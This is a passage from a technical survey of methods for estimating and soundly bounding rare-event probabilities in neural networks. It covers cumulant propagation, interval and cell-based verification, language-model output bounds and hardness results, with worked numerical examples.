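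### The small network by moments

In the small network, y = ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1), where s = x1 + x2 and each input is uniform on [-1, 1]. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so s has mean 0 and variance 2/3. The true density of s is triangular, but moment propagation treats s as Gaussian with σ ≈ 0.816.

The formula for one neuron then gives a mean of 0.326 for ReLU(s), where the true mean is 0.333, and 0.044 for ReLU(s - 1), where the true mean is 0.042. Subtracting gives a mean of 0.282 for y without any sampling. The true mean is 0.292, so the error is about 3%.

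The variance of y depends on how the method treats the covariance between the two neurons. This case is unfavorable for the series because both neurons receive the same s, so their inputs are perfectly correlated.

| Treatment of the two neurons | Mean of y | Variance of y |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | not estimated |
| Variances, no covariance | 0.282 | 0.255 |
| First term of the covariance series | 0.282 | 0.182 |
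| Exact Gaussian covariance | 0.282 | 0.137 |
| True values | 0.292 | 0.144 |

Ignoring the covariance nearly doubles the variance because it doesn't account for the two neurons rising together, which is much the same reason that IBP returned too wide a range. Using the exact Gaussian covariance brings the variance to within about 5% of the true value. The remaining error comes from treating s as Gaussian.

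These are good estimates of the mean and variance, but they give little information about rare events. Even a Gaussian with the exact mean and variance of y gets the probabilities of such events wrong. The standard deviation is 0.380, so y = 1 is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian probability that y reaches 1 is about 0.03, while the true probability is 0.125. The Gaussian also gives a probability of about 0.0007 that y exceeds 1.5, which is 3.18 standard deviations above the mean, and a 22% chance that y is negative. Both are impossible because y always lies between 0 and 1.

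The estimate based on the mean and variance therefore understates the probability of y ≥ 1 by a factor of four and assigns a positive probability to y > 1.5, which is impossible. It would understate the risk if y ≥ 1 were a catastrophe, and raise a false alarm if only y > 1.5 were. Better formulas for the mean and variance cannot help, because both were already exact.

### Cumulants

Describing a distribution more closely takes more numbers, and cumulants are a convenient choice because all of them above the second order are zero for a Gaussian. The partition formula defines them. It sets the average of a product equal to a sum over all the ways of dividing the factors into groups, in which each group contributes its own cumulant, written κ:

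E[X1] = κ(X1)

E[X1X2] = κ(X1)κ(X2) + κ(X1, X2)

E[X1X2X3] = κ(X1)κ(X2)κ(X3) + κ(X1)κ(X2, X3) + κ(X2)κ(X1, X3) + κ(X3)κ(X1, X2) + κ(X1, X2, X3)

Each line introduces one new cumulant, the part that the lower orders don't account for. The first-order cumulant is the mean, and the second-order cumulant is the covariance. The third-order cumulant measures dependence among three variables that doesn't show up in any pair of them. When all three are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable's distribution is.

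*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed propagating cumulants through arithmetic circuits, which are calculations built from additions and multiplications. The method works through the circuit one step at a time and assumes that any cumulant it isn't tracking is zero. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) explained how to do something similar in an MLP, but mainly worked with means and covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order for wide random MLPs.

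The linear step is as simple as it is for covariances. A third-order cumulant of the weighted sums is

κ(z_i, z_j, z_k) = sum over all a, b and c of W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(x_a, x_b, x_c)

Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one weight for each variable. The formula is exact for any distribution. It also implies that when independent variables are summed, their cumulants add. A uniform variable on [-1, 1] has a fourth-order cumulant of -2/15, so s has one of -4/15. The third-order cumulant of s is zero because its distribution is symmetric.

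### Hermite expansions

To propagate cumulants through an activation function, Wu and colleagues first write the function as a sum of polynomials. The usual Taylor series fails for the ReLU, which has a corner at zero. It would also be inconvenient for smooth functions, because the neurons' means and variances appear in infinitely many terms and do not shrink as the network gets wider. Cutting the series off at any point would therefore drop some terms that are not small.

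A Hermite expansion avoids both problems by fitting the function over a whole Gaussian instead of at one point. It uses the polynomials

He0(t) = 1, He1(t) = t, He2(t) = t² - 1, He3(t) = t³ - 3t, He4(t) = t⁴ - 6t² + 3

and so on. With t = (z - μ)/σ, the expansion is

f(z) = c0 + c1σHe1(t) + c2σ²He2(t)/2! + c3σ³He3(t)/3! + ...

The coefficients are the ones in the covariance series, with c0 added for the Gaussian mean. For a ReLU, they are

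c0 = μΦ(α) + σφ(α), c1 = Φ(α), c2 = φ(α)/σ, c3 = -αφ(α)/σ², c4 = (α² - 1)φ(α)/σ³

Truncating the expansion at a given degree in z gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian. Each neuron has its own mean and variance, and therefore its own expansion.

The mean of the output is then

E[f(z)] = c0 + c3κ3/3! + c4κ4/4! + ...

where κ3 and κ4 are the third and fourth cumulants of z, and later terms involve higher cumulants and products of cumulants. The first term is the answer for a Gaussian. The mean and variance of z do not appear separately, because the coefficients already include them.

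In the small network, c4 is -0.733 for the first neuron and 0.173 for the second. With κ4 = -4/15 for s, the fourth-order term adds 0.0081 to the estimated mean of ReLU(s) and subtracts 0.0019 from that of ReLU(s - 1). This raises the estimate for the mean of y from 0.2822 to 0.2923, which removes more than 90% of the error relative to the true value of 0.2917.

The general formula gives any cumulant of the outputs in terms of the cumulants of the inputs. Wu and colleagues organize its terms with diagrams. Each neuron gets a cluster with as many points as the degree of its Hermite polynomial, and a diagram sorts all the points into groups. Each group contributes one cumulant. A diagram counts only if its groups link all the clusters and no group consists of just one or two points from a single cluster. Such a group represents a mean or variance that the Hermite coefficients already account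 for. For two neurons with Gaussian inputs, the only diagrams left have k points in each cluster and pair every point in one with a point in the other. Their sum is the covariance series of Wright and colleagues, which is therefore the second-order case of cumulant propagation.

### Where to stop, and three changes to the basic method

The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 covariance entries, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although symmetry makes many of them duplicates. For layers of n neurons, the linear step for order K takes roughly n^(K+1) multiplications. A program therefore tracks cumulants only up to a maximum order K and treats nearly all higher ones as zero. It also keeps only finitely many diagrams at each activation function.

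We can expect this to work because of the central limit theorem. Each neuron in a wide random network receives a sum of many small, weakly related contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian and its higher cumulants are small. The method starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the lowest-order deviations from them, as the Alignment Research Center explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. But Wu and colleagues found from their error analysis that the basic version described so far needed two changes for its error to shrink as networks get wider.

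The first repair concerns cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Two different neurons in a wide random layer of n neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or about 0.06 when n is 256. Its square is far smaller, so the first term of the covariance series is usually enough. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the correct value is 0.341. This kind of error occurs at every neuron in every layer, and making the network wider doesn't reduce it.

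The solution is to treat the square of the activation function as another activation function and calculate its mean directly. The variance is then E[f(z)²] - E[f(z)]², which for a Gaussian input needs only the two formulas for one neuron. At higher orders, Wu and colleagues work with what they call power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of different neurons. For example,

κ(X_i, X_i, X_j) = κ(X_i², X_j) - 2κ(X_i)κ(X_i, X_j)

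The right side never repeats a neuron within a cumulant, so the terms that the program leaves out are small again.

The second repair applies when K is odd. With K = 1, for example, the method tracks only means, so it has no variance to put into the formula for a ReLU, even though a neuron whose input has mean zero and standard deviation σ has an output mean of 0.4σ. So the program also tracks the sum of all the variances in the layer. To estimate the variance of a neuron's input in the next layer, it multiplies the average variance by the sum of the neuron's squared weights. This ignores differences between neurons, but random weights mix so many neurons together that the differences largely average out.

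For K = 3, the extra number is the sum of κ(X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j) over all pairs of neurons. Fourth-order cumulants with neurons paired this way are larger than the others and too large to treat as zero, but their sum captures their main effect on the next layer. An "augmented" version of the algorithm keeps more information about the next order than this sum, which improves its accuracy but requires more computation.

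The third change saves computation without changing the answer. At K = 3, the basic algorithm stores the whole block of n³ third-order cumulants and multiplies it by the weights at every layer, which takes on the order of n⁴ operations. Many of these cumulants arise from products of covariances, such as one between neurons i and j and another between j and k. The factorized version therefore stores the block as three matrices A, B and C, whose columns multiply together to give the cumulants:

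κ(x_i, x_j, x_k) = sum over m of A_im B_jm C_km, averaged over the orderings of i, j and k

To apply a weight matrix W, the program only has to compute WA, WB and WC. This takes on the order of n³ operations if the number of columns is proportional to n.

After one layer of 256 neurons, the three matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers, compared with 17 million in the full block. But every layer adds another 6n columns, which all later layers must propagate. Total computation therefore grows with the square of the depth, rather than in proportion to depth as in the basic version. The factorized version is faster when the network is wide enough for its depth, and it is the version that Wu and colleagues prove can beat sampling on average over random networks.

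### Why the estimates are unsound

None of these methods bounds the terms it leaves out. There are good reasons to expect those terms to be small in a wide random network, but the methods do not check this for the network they are given.

A three-variable example shows what a method with K = 2 can miss. Let x1, x2 and x3 each equal 1 or -1 with probability 1/2, with x1 and x2 independent. A neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 - 2) is active only when all three variables are 1. This happens with probability 1/4 if x3 = x1x2, 0 if x3 = -x1x2, and 1/8 if x3 is independent of the other two. In all three cases, each variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and every pair is uncorrelated, so the method gives the same answer.

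The third-order cumulant does distinguish the cases, since it is 1, -1 and 0 respectively. But the same construction with more variables hides the dependence at a higher order, so no fixed K is safe for every network. The Alignment Research Center expects this to matter in practice. It says that specific higher-order deviations can become much more important in a trained network, and that the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track.

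Errors also carry over from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer of the small network contains a neuron that computes ReLU(y - 1). Since y never exceeds 1, this neuron always outputs 0. Treating y as a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives the neuron a mean of 0.0046, and this error carries into the calculations for later layers. IBP makes a larger error at the same point, since its range of [-1, 2] for y becomes [0, 1] for the new neuron. But that range still contains the true value, and its width shows that the answer may be imprecise, while the estimate of 0.0046 gives no indication of its error.

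A large weight can turn a small error of this kind into a large one. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and moment matching replaces it with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1. The final output is a weight a if the hidden neuron exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0. But the Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, which makes the estimated mean output 0.023a, or 23 when a is 1,000. Macdonald and Wäldchen note that nothing guarantees the quality of the approximation after several layers, and the error of Wu and colleagues' algorithm grows with depth, while the error of sampling does not.

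Tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimate of a mean, but it can produce something that isn't a probability distribution at all. The Gram-Charlier expansion, which Fischer and colleagues use, adjusts a Gaussian density for the third cumulant by multiplying it by

1 + κ3 He3(t)/(6σ³)

where t is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For y, the true third cumulant is 0.049, and the factor is about 1 + 0.15(t³ - 3t). The correction raises the estimated probability that y reaches 1 from 0.031 to 0.057, which is closer to the true value of 0.125. It also raises the estimated probability that y exceeds 1.5, which is impossible, from 0.0007 to 0.0042.

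Below the mean, the factor is negative when t is less than about -2.4, and the estimated probability that y is below -0.5 is -0.004. A program can detect a negative probability and replace it with zero, but it has no comparable way to detect that 0.0042 is wrong.

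## Sound bounds on probabilities

Several methods combine the guarantees of interval methods with a distribution over the inputs to compute a range that is certain to contain the probability of an event. These ranges can be narrow for networks with a handful of inputs. With hundreds of inputs, they are usually far too wide to rule out a one-in-a-billion event, unless the inputs have special structure.

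### Tail limits from exact moments

If the mean μ and variance σ² of an output are exactly right, they already limit how often the output can be large. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution and any t > 0:

P(y ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

The proof uses the fact that, for any u ≥ 0, (y - μ + u)² is at least (t + u)² whenever y ≥ μ + t. The probability that y ≥ μ + t is therefore at most the average of (y - μ + u)² divided by (t + u)², which is (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². Choosing u = σ²/t makes this bound as small as possible and gives the formula.

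For the small network, the exact mean is 7/24 and the exact variance is 83/576. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 9% on the probability that y is at least 1.5, although y never exceeds 1. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be lower, because a variable that equals 1.5 with probability 0.09 and about 0.172 otherwise has the same mean and variance as y. The Gaussian estimate for the same event was 0.0007, which is much closer to the true value of zero for y but more than a hundred times too low for the two-valued variable.

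Using higher moments lowers the limit slowly. The exact fourth moment of y lowers it to 2.1%, and it doesn't fall below one in a billion until the 36th moment. With only a mean and variance, the limit is that low only for values at least 31,600 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by six standard deviations is already below one in a billion.

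Cantelli's inequality also needs exact moments, or sound bounds on them, to give a sound bound on a probability. In a deep network, moment propagation only estimates the moments, so using them in the inequality gives only an estimate of the bound.

### Adding up cells

Another approach cuts the input set into cells and runs a sound verifier on each one. A cell is bad if the verifier proves that every input in it causes the event, safe if it proves that none does, and unresolved otherwise. Then

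P(bad cells) ≤ P(event) ≤ P(bad cells) + P(unresolved cells)

In the small network, the true probability that y exceeds 0.9 is 0.151. Cutting each input's range into four equal parts gives 16 cells, each with probability 1/16. A verifier that tracks the shared sum s, such as a zonotope or CROWN, finds one bad cell, where s is always at least 1, ten safe cells, and five unresolved ones. The probability therefore lies between 1/16 and 6/16. IBP would miss the bad cell because the two neurons have ranges [1, 2] and [0, 1] there, which allow y to be anything from 0 to 2.

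| Method | Range for P(y > 0.9) |
|---|---|
| Cantelli's inequality with exact moments | 0 to 0.280 |
| 16 cells | 0.0625 to 0.375 |
| 64 cells | 0.094 to 0.234 |
| 256 cells | 0.109 to 0.176 |
| True value | 0.151 |

All the unresolved cells here contain some inputs that cause the event and some that don't, so narrowing the range requires smaller cells rather than a better verifier. If each input is split into n parts, the range is about 1.1/n wide, so a width of 0.001 takes about 1,100 parts per input, or 1.2 million cells.

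The same resolution with ten inputs would take more than 10^30 cells. Splitting only the unresolved cells greatly reduces their number when there are two inputs, because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is then a line. With ten inputs, the boundary has nine dimensions and may still cross about 10^27 cells.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) notes that the problem is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. An efficient method that works for every network is therefore unlikely.

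### Inputs without limits

Verifiers generally need a bounded set of inputs, but a Gaussian input can take any value. The usual remedy is to cut off each input at r standard deviations and add the leftover probability to the upper limit. With 256 independent Gaussian inputs, the probability that at least one falls outside is at most

256 × 2(1 - Φ(r))

With 256 inputs, the cut must be at about r = 7 standard deviations to keep the probability that any input falls outside it below 10^-9. With a cut at three standard deviations, each input stays inside 99.7% of the time, but at least one of the 256 falls outside about 50% of the time, so no upper bound could be lower than that.

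The wider box makes the verifier's bounds looser. Suppose a neuron adds up the 256 inputs with equal weights. Its interval extends 112 of its own standard deviations on each side, although it goes beyond six only about twice in a billion samples. A ball gives a tighter bound. One with a radius of 21 standard deviations also leaves out less than 10^-9 of the probability, and it limits the same neuron to 21 of its standard deviations. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) describes a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that starts from such a ball or ellipsoid and computes another ellipsoid that contains the outputs.

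### Splitting the most probable boxes first

Boetius and colleagues built the cell method into a program that handles unbounded inputs automatically. The program keeps a list of unresolved boxes. In each round it takes the most probable ones, bounds the network on them with CROWN and resolves those it can. It cuts the others in two and returns them to the list. It cuts an input with no upper limit at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the unbounded last piece counts as unresolved until the program resolves it. The lower bound on the probability never falls and the upper bound never rises, so a user can stop at any time and keep a sound range.

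The program uses boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute for independent inputs and for many other distributions. It handles correlated Gaussian inputs by adding a first layer that computes them from independent ones. Splitting on neurons, which works best for ordinary verification, would create slanted regions whose probabilities take much more computation.

One test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between uncrewed aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. With uniformly distributed inputs, one of the networks violates a safety property 1.43% of the time. An exact method took almost nine hours to compute this figure. Boetius and colleagues obtained a range of 0.17% to 2.92% in ten seconds and 1.12% to 1.75% in an hour, on an older desktop computer with no GPU. For a network with a true rate of 0.15%, they obtained a range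 of 0.08% to 0.29% in an hour.

The number of inputs affects the running time much more than the number of neurons does. In a second test, the program checked whether networks that predict income from census data treat men and women alike. It finished within half an hour with up to seven inputs, but reached the one-hour time limit with eight. Enlarging the four-input network to 10,000 neurons made little difference, although Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated. Their analysis also leaves out rounding errors.

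### Lines instead of cells

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses linear functions instead of cells. CROWN provides one linear function that is never above the output and another that is never below it, across the whole input box. Whenever the lower function exceeds a threshold, so does the output, and whenever the output exceeds it, so does the upper function. The probability that the output exceeds the threshold therefore lies between the probabilities that the lower and upper functions do. Both functions are weighted sums of the inputs, which are much easier to handle than a network.

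For the small network, s - (s + 2)/4 ≤ y ≤ s/2 + 1. The lower bound on y exceeds 0.9 when s is above 1.87, and the upper bound does when s is above -0.2. The probability that y exceeds 0.9 is therefore between 0.002 and 0.595. This range is sound but wider than the one from 16 cells.

The method becomes more useful when there are many independent inputs. Suppose each one varies symmetrically around its mean by at most ε, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared weights. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the weighted sum exceeds its mean by t or more to

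exp(-t²/(2ε²‖A‖²))

This falls quickly as t grows, reaching 10^-9 at t = 6.4ε‖A‖. But 784 equally weighted inputs could raise the sum by as much as 28ε‖A‖, and a worst-case analysis has to allow for that.

Weng and colleagues measured how much larger the noise could be if the classification had to stay the same with a probability of at least 99.99% instead of always. On handwritten digits, the gain was 76% for a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons and 34% with four layers. For a seven-layer network that classifies color photographs, it was only 11%. Lowering the requirement for that network from 99.99% to 5% raised the permitted noise by less than another 1%. The looseness of the linear functions, which worsens as the box grows, therefore limits the method in deeper networks.

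The 99.99% is a proved limit on a probability over the noise, although Weng and colleagues call it a "confidence". The proof covers only independent, bounded noise. For Gaussian noise, they set the standard deviation to at most a third of the box's half-width and do not account for the probability that the noise falls outside the box. With 784 independent pixels and the largest allowed standard deviation, at least one pixel would leave the box 88% of the time, and the linear functions need not hold there. The Gaussian version is therefore an approximation, and its formulas in the paper use an approximation sign.

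### Segments and stars

Some input sets break into only a few pieces, however many neurons the network has. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, consider inputs on a straight line. A ReLU layer turns the line into a chain of straight pieces, and the program computes the probability of each piece. In the small network, the line from (-1, -1) to (1, 1) breaks where s = 0 and s = 1. If the inputs are uniformly distributed on this line, the pieces have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The output is 0 on the first piece, rises linearly from 0 to 1 on the second and is 1 on the third. The probability that y exceeds 0.9 is therefore exactly 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275 for inputs on this line.

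A large network makes too many pieces to track individually. The system, first called ApproxLine and later GenProve, therefore encloses groups of short neighboring pieces in boxes and gives each box their combined probability. At the end, a box's probability counts toward the lower bound if the box lies entirely inside the event, and toward the upper bound if it overlaps the event at all.

Mirman and colleagues applied this to a network that generates faces, followed by one that recognizes features such as baldness. Together, the two networks have nearly 100,000 neurons. Moving along a line between two points in the generator's input space gradually changes one face into another, and they bounded how often a feature that both faces share is still recognized along the way. Over 100 pairs of faces, the average range was less than 0.002 wide and took under 30 seconds to compute. In one case,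 which added a mustache to a face, the range was 0.83522 to 0.83528.

Analysis with zonotopes did not prove anything on these tasks. Any convex shape that contains all the images on the path between the two end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which isn't a realistic face. Mirman and colleagues get precise results because they consider only a single line of inputs, and those results do not cover images even slightly off that line.

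ProbStars are another kind of piece, and they allow Gaussian inputs in several dimensions. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a center c, a matrix V and a vector α of Gaussian variables that must satisfy Cα ≤ d. The points in the set are c + Vα. A weight matrix changes only c and V, while an unstable ReLU splits the set in two and adds a condition on α to each half. Since α stays the same throughout, the probability of a final piece is the Gaussian probability that α satisfies all of the piece's conditions.

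Tran and colleagues used ProbStars on ACAS Xu. For one network and property, the calculation produced 376,352 final pieces in 21 minutes on 16 processor cores and gave a violation probability of 9.07 × 10^-6. But this covers only inputs inside a cutoff of three standard deviations, which hold 98.66% of the probability when there are five inputs. Adding the remaining probability raises the upper limit to 1.34%, almost 1,500 times the calculated value. A faster version drops pieces with a probability below 10^-5 and adds their possible contribution to the upper limit. It took under four minutes, but even inside the cutoff its range was 3.9 × 10^-6 to 0.054.

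The exact figure also disagrees with sampling. Ten million random inputs produced four violations, a rate of 4 × 10^-7, but the calculation predicts about 90. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, and Tran and colleagues do not discuss it. The calculation and the sampling may have used different input distributions, or the numerical integration may be inaccurate. Until someone finds the cause, the figure is weak support for the claim that the method gives exact probabilities.

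### Approximations with a proved error

A method can also approximate the whole output distribution and prove a bound on the error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) does this with a mixture of Gaussians, for networks with random weights and a fixed input. The error is a Wasserstein distance W, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

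This distance is convenient because it passes through layers in a simple way. If a layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L, it increases W by a factor of at most L. Each layer also adds an error e for its own approximations, so

new W ≤ L × old W + e

Moment propagation has no equivalent of this running total, but the total can grow exponentially with depth if L is above 1 in most layers. The paper therefore offers a tighter version that uses a separate L for each region of an activation function's input.

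Turning W into a limit on a rare event is harder. If Q is the probability under the approximation, then for any t > 0

P(y ≥ a) ≤ Q(y ≥ a - t) + W²/t²

The last term covers probability mass that moved by more than t. For this term to be below 10^-9 when t is 0.1, W must be at most about 3 × 10^-6. An approximation that is excellent by ordinary standards can still have a much larger W.

### Bounds on a language model's answers

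For a fixed prompt, the cell method works on language models without any analysis of their layers. A single run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explore a tree of possible answers. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model once to find all its continuations. When an answer is complete, an automatic checker decides whether it breaks a given rule. The total probability of the rule-breaking answers found so far is a lower bound on the probability of a violation, and adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives an upper bound.

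Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 300 prompts that asked for a continuation of provocative text, with answers of up to 32 tokens. BEAVER bounded the average probability of a toxic continuation between 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B and between 68% and 97% for Gemma-3-12B, taking about two minutes per prompt. A rival method, which draws answers at random and adds up their exact probabilities, is also sound. With the same limit on model runs, BEAVER proved that 7.6 times as many prompts as the rival method did had more than a 10% chance of a toxic answer.

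These bounds are good for proving that a model is unsafe but much less useful for proving that harm is rare, because the upper limit cannot fall below the unresolved probability, which averaged 22 percentage points for Qwen3-4B. Longer answers make this worse. If a model gave its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most likely 32-token answer would have a probability of about 3%, and its most likely 500-token answer about 10^-23, so covering most of the probability would take an enormous number of answers.

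### Statistical certificates

Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts at random from a much larger set of adversarial prompts, so they could draw conclusions about the whole set. For one such set, they found with 95% confidence that each of the five models has more than a 10% chance of revealing a leaked email address on at least 42% of the prompts. The bound for each individual prompt is sound, but the 42% is a statistical certificate, which can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative.

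The figure comes from a Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. Its upper end is the highest failure rate at which seeing so few failures would not be too surprising, and its lower end is the lowest rate at which seeing so many would not be too surprising. With no failures in N samples, the one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/N.

Even for common events, sampling needs many runs to give a narrow interval. Mirman and colleagues required an interval narrower than 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. That takes nearly four million runs if the probability is close to one half, and sampling often exceeded their 60-second limit.

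Sound methods can be faster than statistical ones when there are few inputs. Boetius and colleagues compared their branch-and-bound program with ε-ProVe, which gives upper limits at 99.9% confidence. On an ACAS Xu network with a true violation rate of 1.43%, ε-ProVe gave a limit of 3.61% after 65 seconds, while branch and bound gave a sound limit of 2.92% after 10 seconds. Branch and bound produced a tighter limit in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

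Randomized smoothing gives a statistical certificate for a modified classifier. This classifier runs the original network on many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p above 1/2 under the noise, the ideal smoothed classifier returns it for every input within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

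Computing p exactly is impractical for a large network, so users replace it with a Clopper–Pearson lower limit. If 100,000 noisy runs all agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Extending the radius to 6σ would take about seven billion runs, all agreeing. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its answer within the radius.

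## What has been proved about looseness and error

Researchers have proved theorems about how loose sound bounds can be and how far off estimates can be. Some of these theorems hold for every network, some for at least one specially built network, and some only on average over random weights.

| Result | Networks | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification is NP-hard | No fast method is likely to work on all of them | Every input in a set |
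| IBP can be almost exact | One specially built network for each function | Every box |
| IBP and single-neuron relaxations cannot be exact for certain functions | Every network that computes the function | At least one box |
| Multi-neuron relaxations can be wrong by any amount | At least one network for each amount | A given input set |
| IBP intervals widen with every layer | Average over random networks | Every input in a box |
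| Cumulant propagation has a small squared error | Average over random networks | Average over Gaussian inputs |

### Why exact answers are hard

Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give this as the reason most verifiers are incomplete.

A logic problem called 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x1 or not x3 or x4". Nobody knows of a fast method that works on every list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

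A small network can encode 3-SAT. Let each input lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and let t be the sum of a clause's three terms, with "not x" counting as 1 - x. For each clause, the network computes 1 - ReLU(1 - t), which is 1 if the clause is satisfied. To penalize in-between values such as 1/2, it also subtracts C(x - ReLU(2x - 1)) for each variable x, where C is the number of clauses. The total, y, can reach C if some assignment satisfies every clause, and otherwise never exceeds C - 1. A verifier that could always find the maximum of y to within less than 1/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

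Estimating probabilities is hard for the same reason. If the inputs are random zeros and ones, then ReLU(y - C + 1) equals 1 when every clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause. With 100 variables, the mean is about 8 × 10^-31 if there is a single solution and 0 if there is none. A method that could always tell these two cases apart would solve 3-SAT.

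This doesn't rule out a small absolute error, which sampling can achieve on any network with an output between 0 and 1. The hard part is estimating a very small probability to within, say, a factor of two.

### How fast intervals widen in a random network

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how loose bounds are on a typical network. A short calculation shows how loose IBP's bounds are in a random network.

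Suppose every layer has n neurons and no biases, and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice for ReLU networks. If every input has radius r, a neuron in the first layer has a radius of r times the sum of its n absolute weights. The average absolute value of such a Gaussian is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average radius is

r × n × √(2/π) × √(2/n) = 2r√(n/π) ≈ 1.13√n × r

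For n = 256, the first layer multiplies the radius by 18.

The ReLU then halves it on average. For any interval [l, u],

(ReLU(u) - ReLU(l)) + (ReLU(-l) - ReLU(-u)) = u - l

The first bracket is the interval's width after the ReLU. The second is what that width would be if all the neuron's weights had the opposite signs, which is equally likely. The two widths add up to the original width, so their average is half of it. Each later layer therefore multiplies the radius by √(n/π), which is about 9 when n = 256. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) derive this factor, and similar ones for other common weight initializations, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*.

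The actual signals do not grow this way, because the variance 2/n keeps the mean square of a typical neuron's output near 1 in every layer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons and an output layer, IBP multiplies the radius by about 18 × 9⁴, or 120,000. A box of radius 7 misses fewer than one in a billion samples of 256 Gaussian inputs. For this box, IBP returns an output interval of radius about 840,000, while a typical output has a size of about 1.4.

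Some of this width is necessary, because the corners of the box are much farther from the center than typical inputs are. But a random matrix of this kind lengthens a vector by a factor of at most about 2√2, and a ReLU never lengthens one. Applied layer by layer, these limits imply that no input in the box can produce an output larger than about 10,000, so the IBP interval is at least 80 times too wide.

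The excess comes from ignoring cancellation. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies this in networks without ReLUs. IBP is exact after one layer. After two, the true radius is |W2W1|r, but IBP computes |W2||W1|r, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. With random Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, the true width averages about 1.25/√n of the IBP width, or 5.6% for n = 500. The fraction is about √2 times larger with ReLUs between the two layers. In deeper networks without ReLUs, it shrinks exponentially with depth.

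Smaller weights do not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues propose weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which keeps the average IBP width constant from layer to layer and makes it easier to train networks for tight bounds. For n = 256, these weights are about nine times smaller than usual, so each layer also shrinks the true signals about nine times more. Mao and colleagues point out that the ratio of true width to IBP width stays the same.

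### When intervals can be exact

How loose IBP is depends on how a network computes its function. The small network y = ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1) had an IBP range of [-1, 2], but the same function can also take the form

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(s))

With s in [-2, 2], the inner ReLU gives [0, 2], subtracting from 1 gives [-1, 1], and the outer ReLU gives [0, 1]. The final subtraction also gives [0, 1], which is the exact range. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses steps like these to represent every monotone function of one variable with finitely many linear pieces as a network whose IBP bounds are exact.

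Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box in the region. So requiring tight interval bounds does not limit which continuous functions a network can approximate. But the theorem concerns a network built for the purpose, and developers usually need to analyze an existing one. According to Mirman and colleagues, converting an arbitrary network into a form that can be analyzed with intervals is NP-hard.

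Exactness also severely restricts the weights. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP is exact on every box only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Mao and colleagues' result implies that with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and no zero weights, only 511 of the 65,536 signs relating inputs to outputs can be chosen freely.

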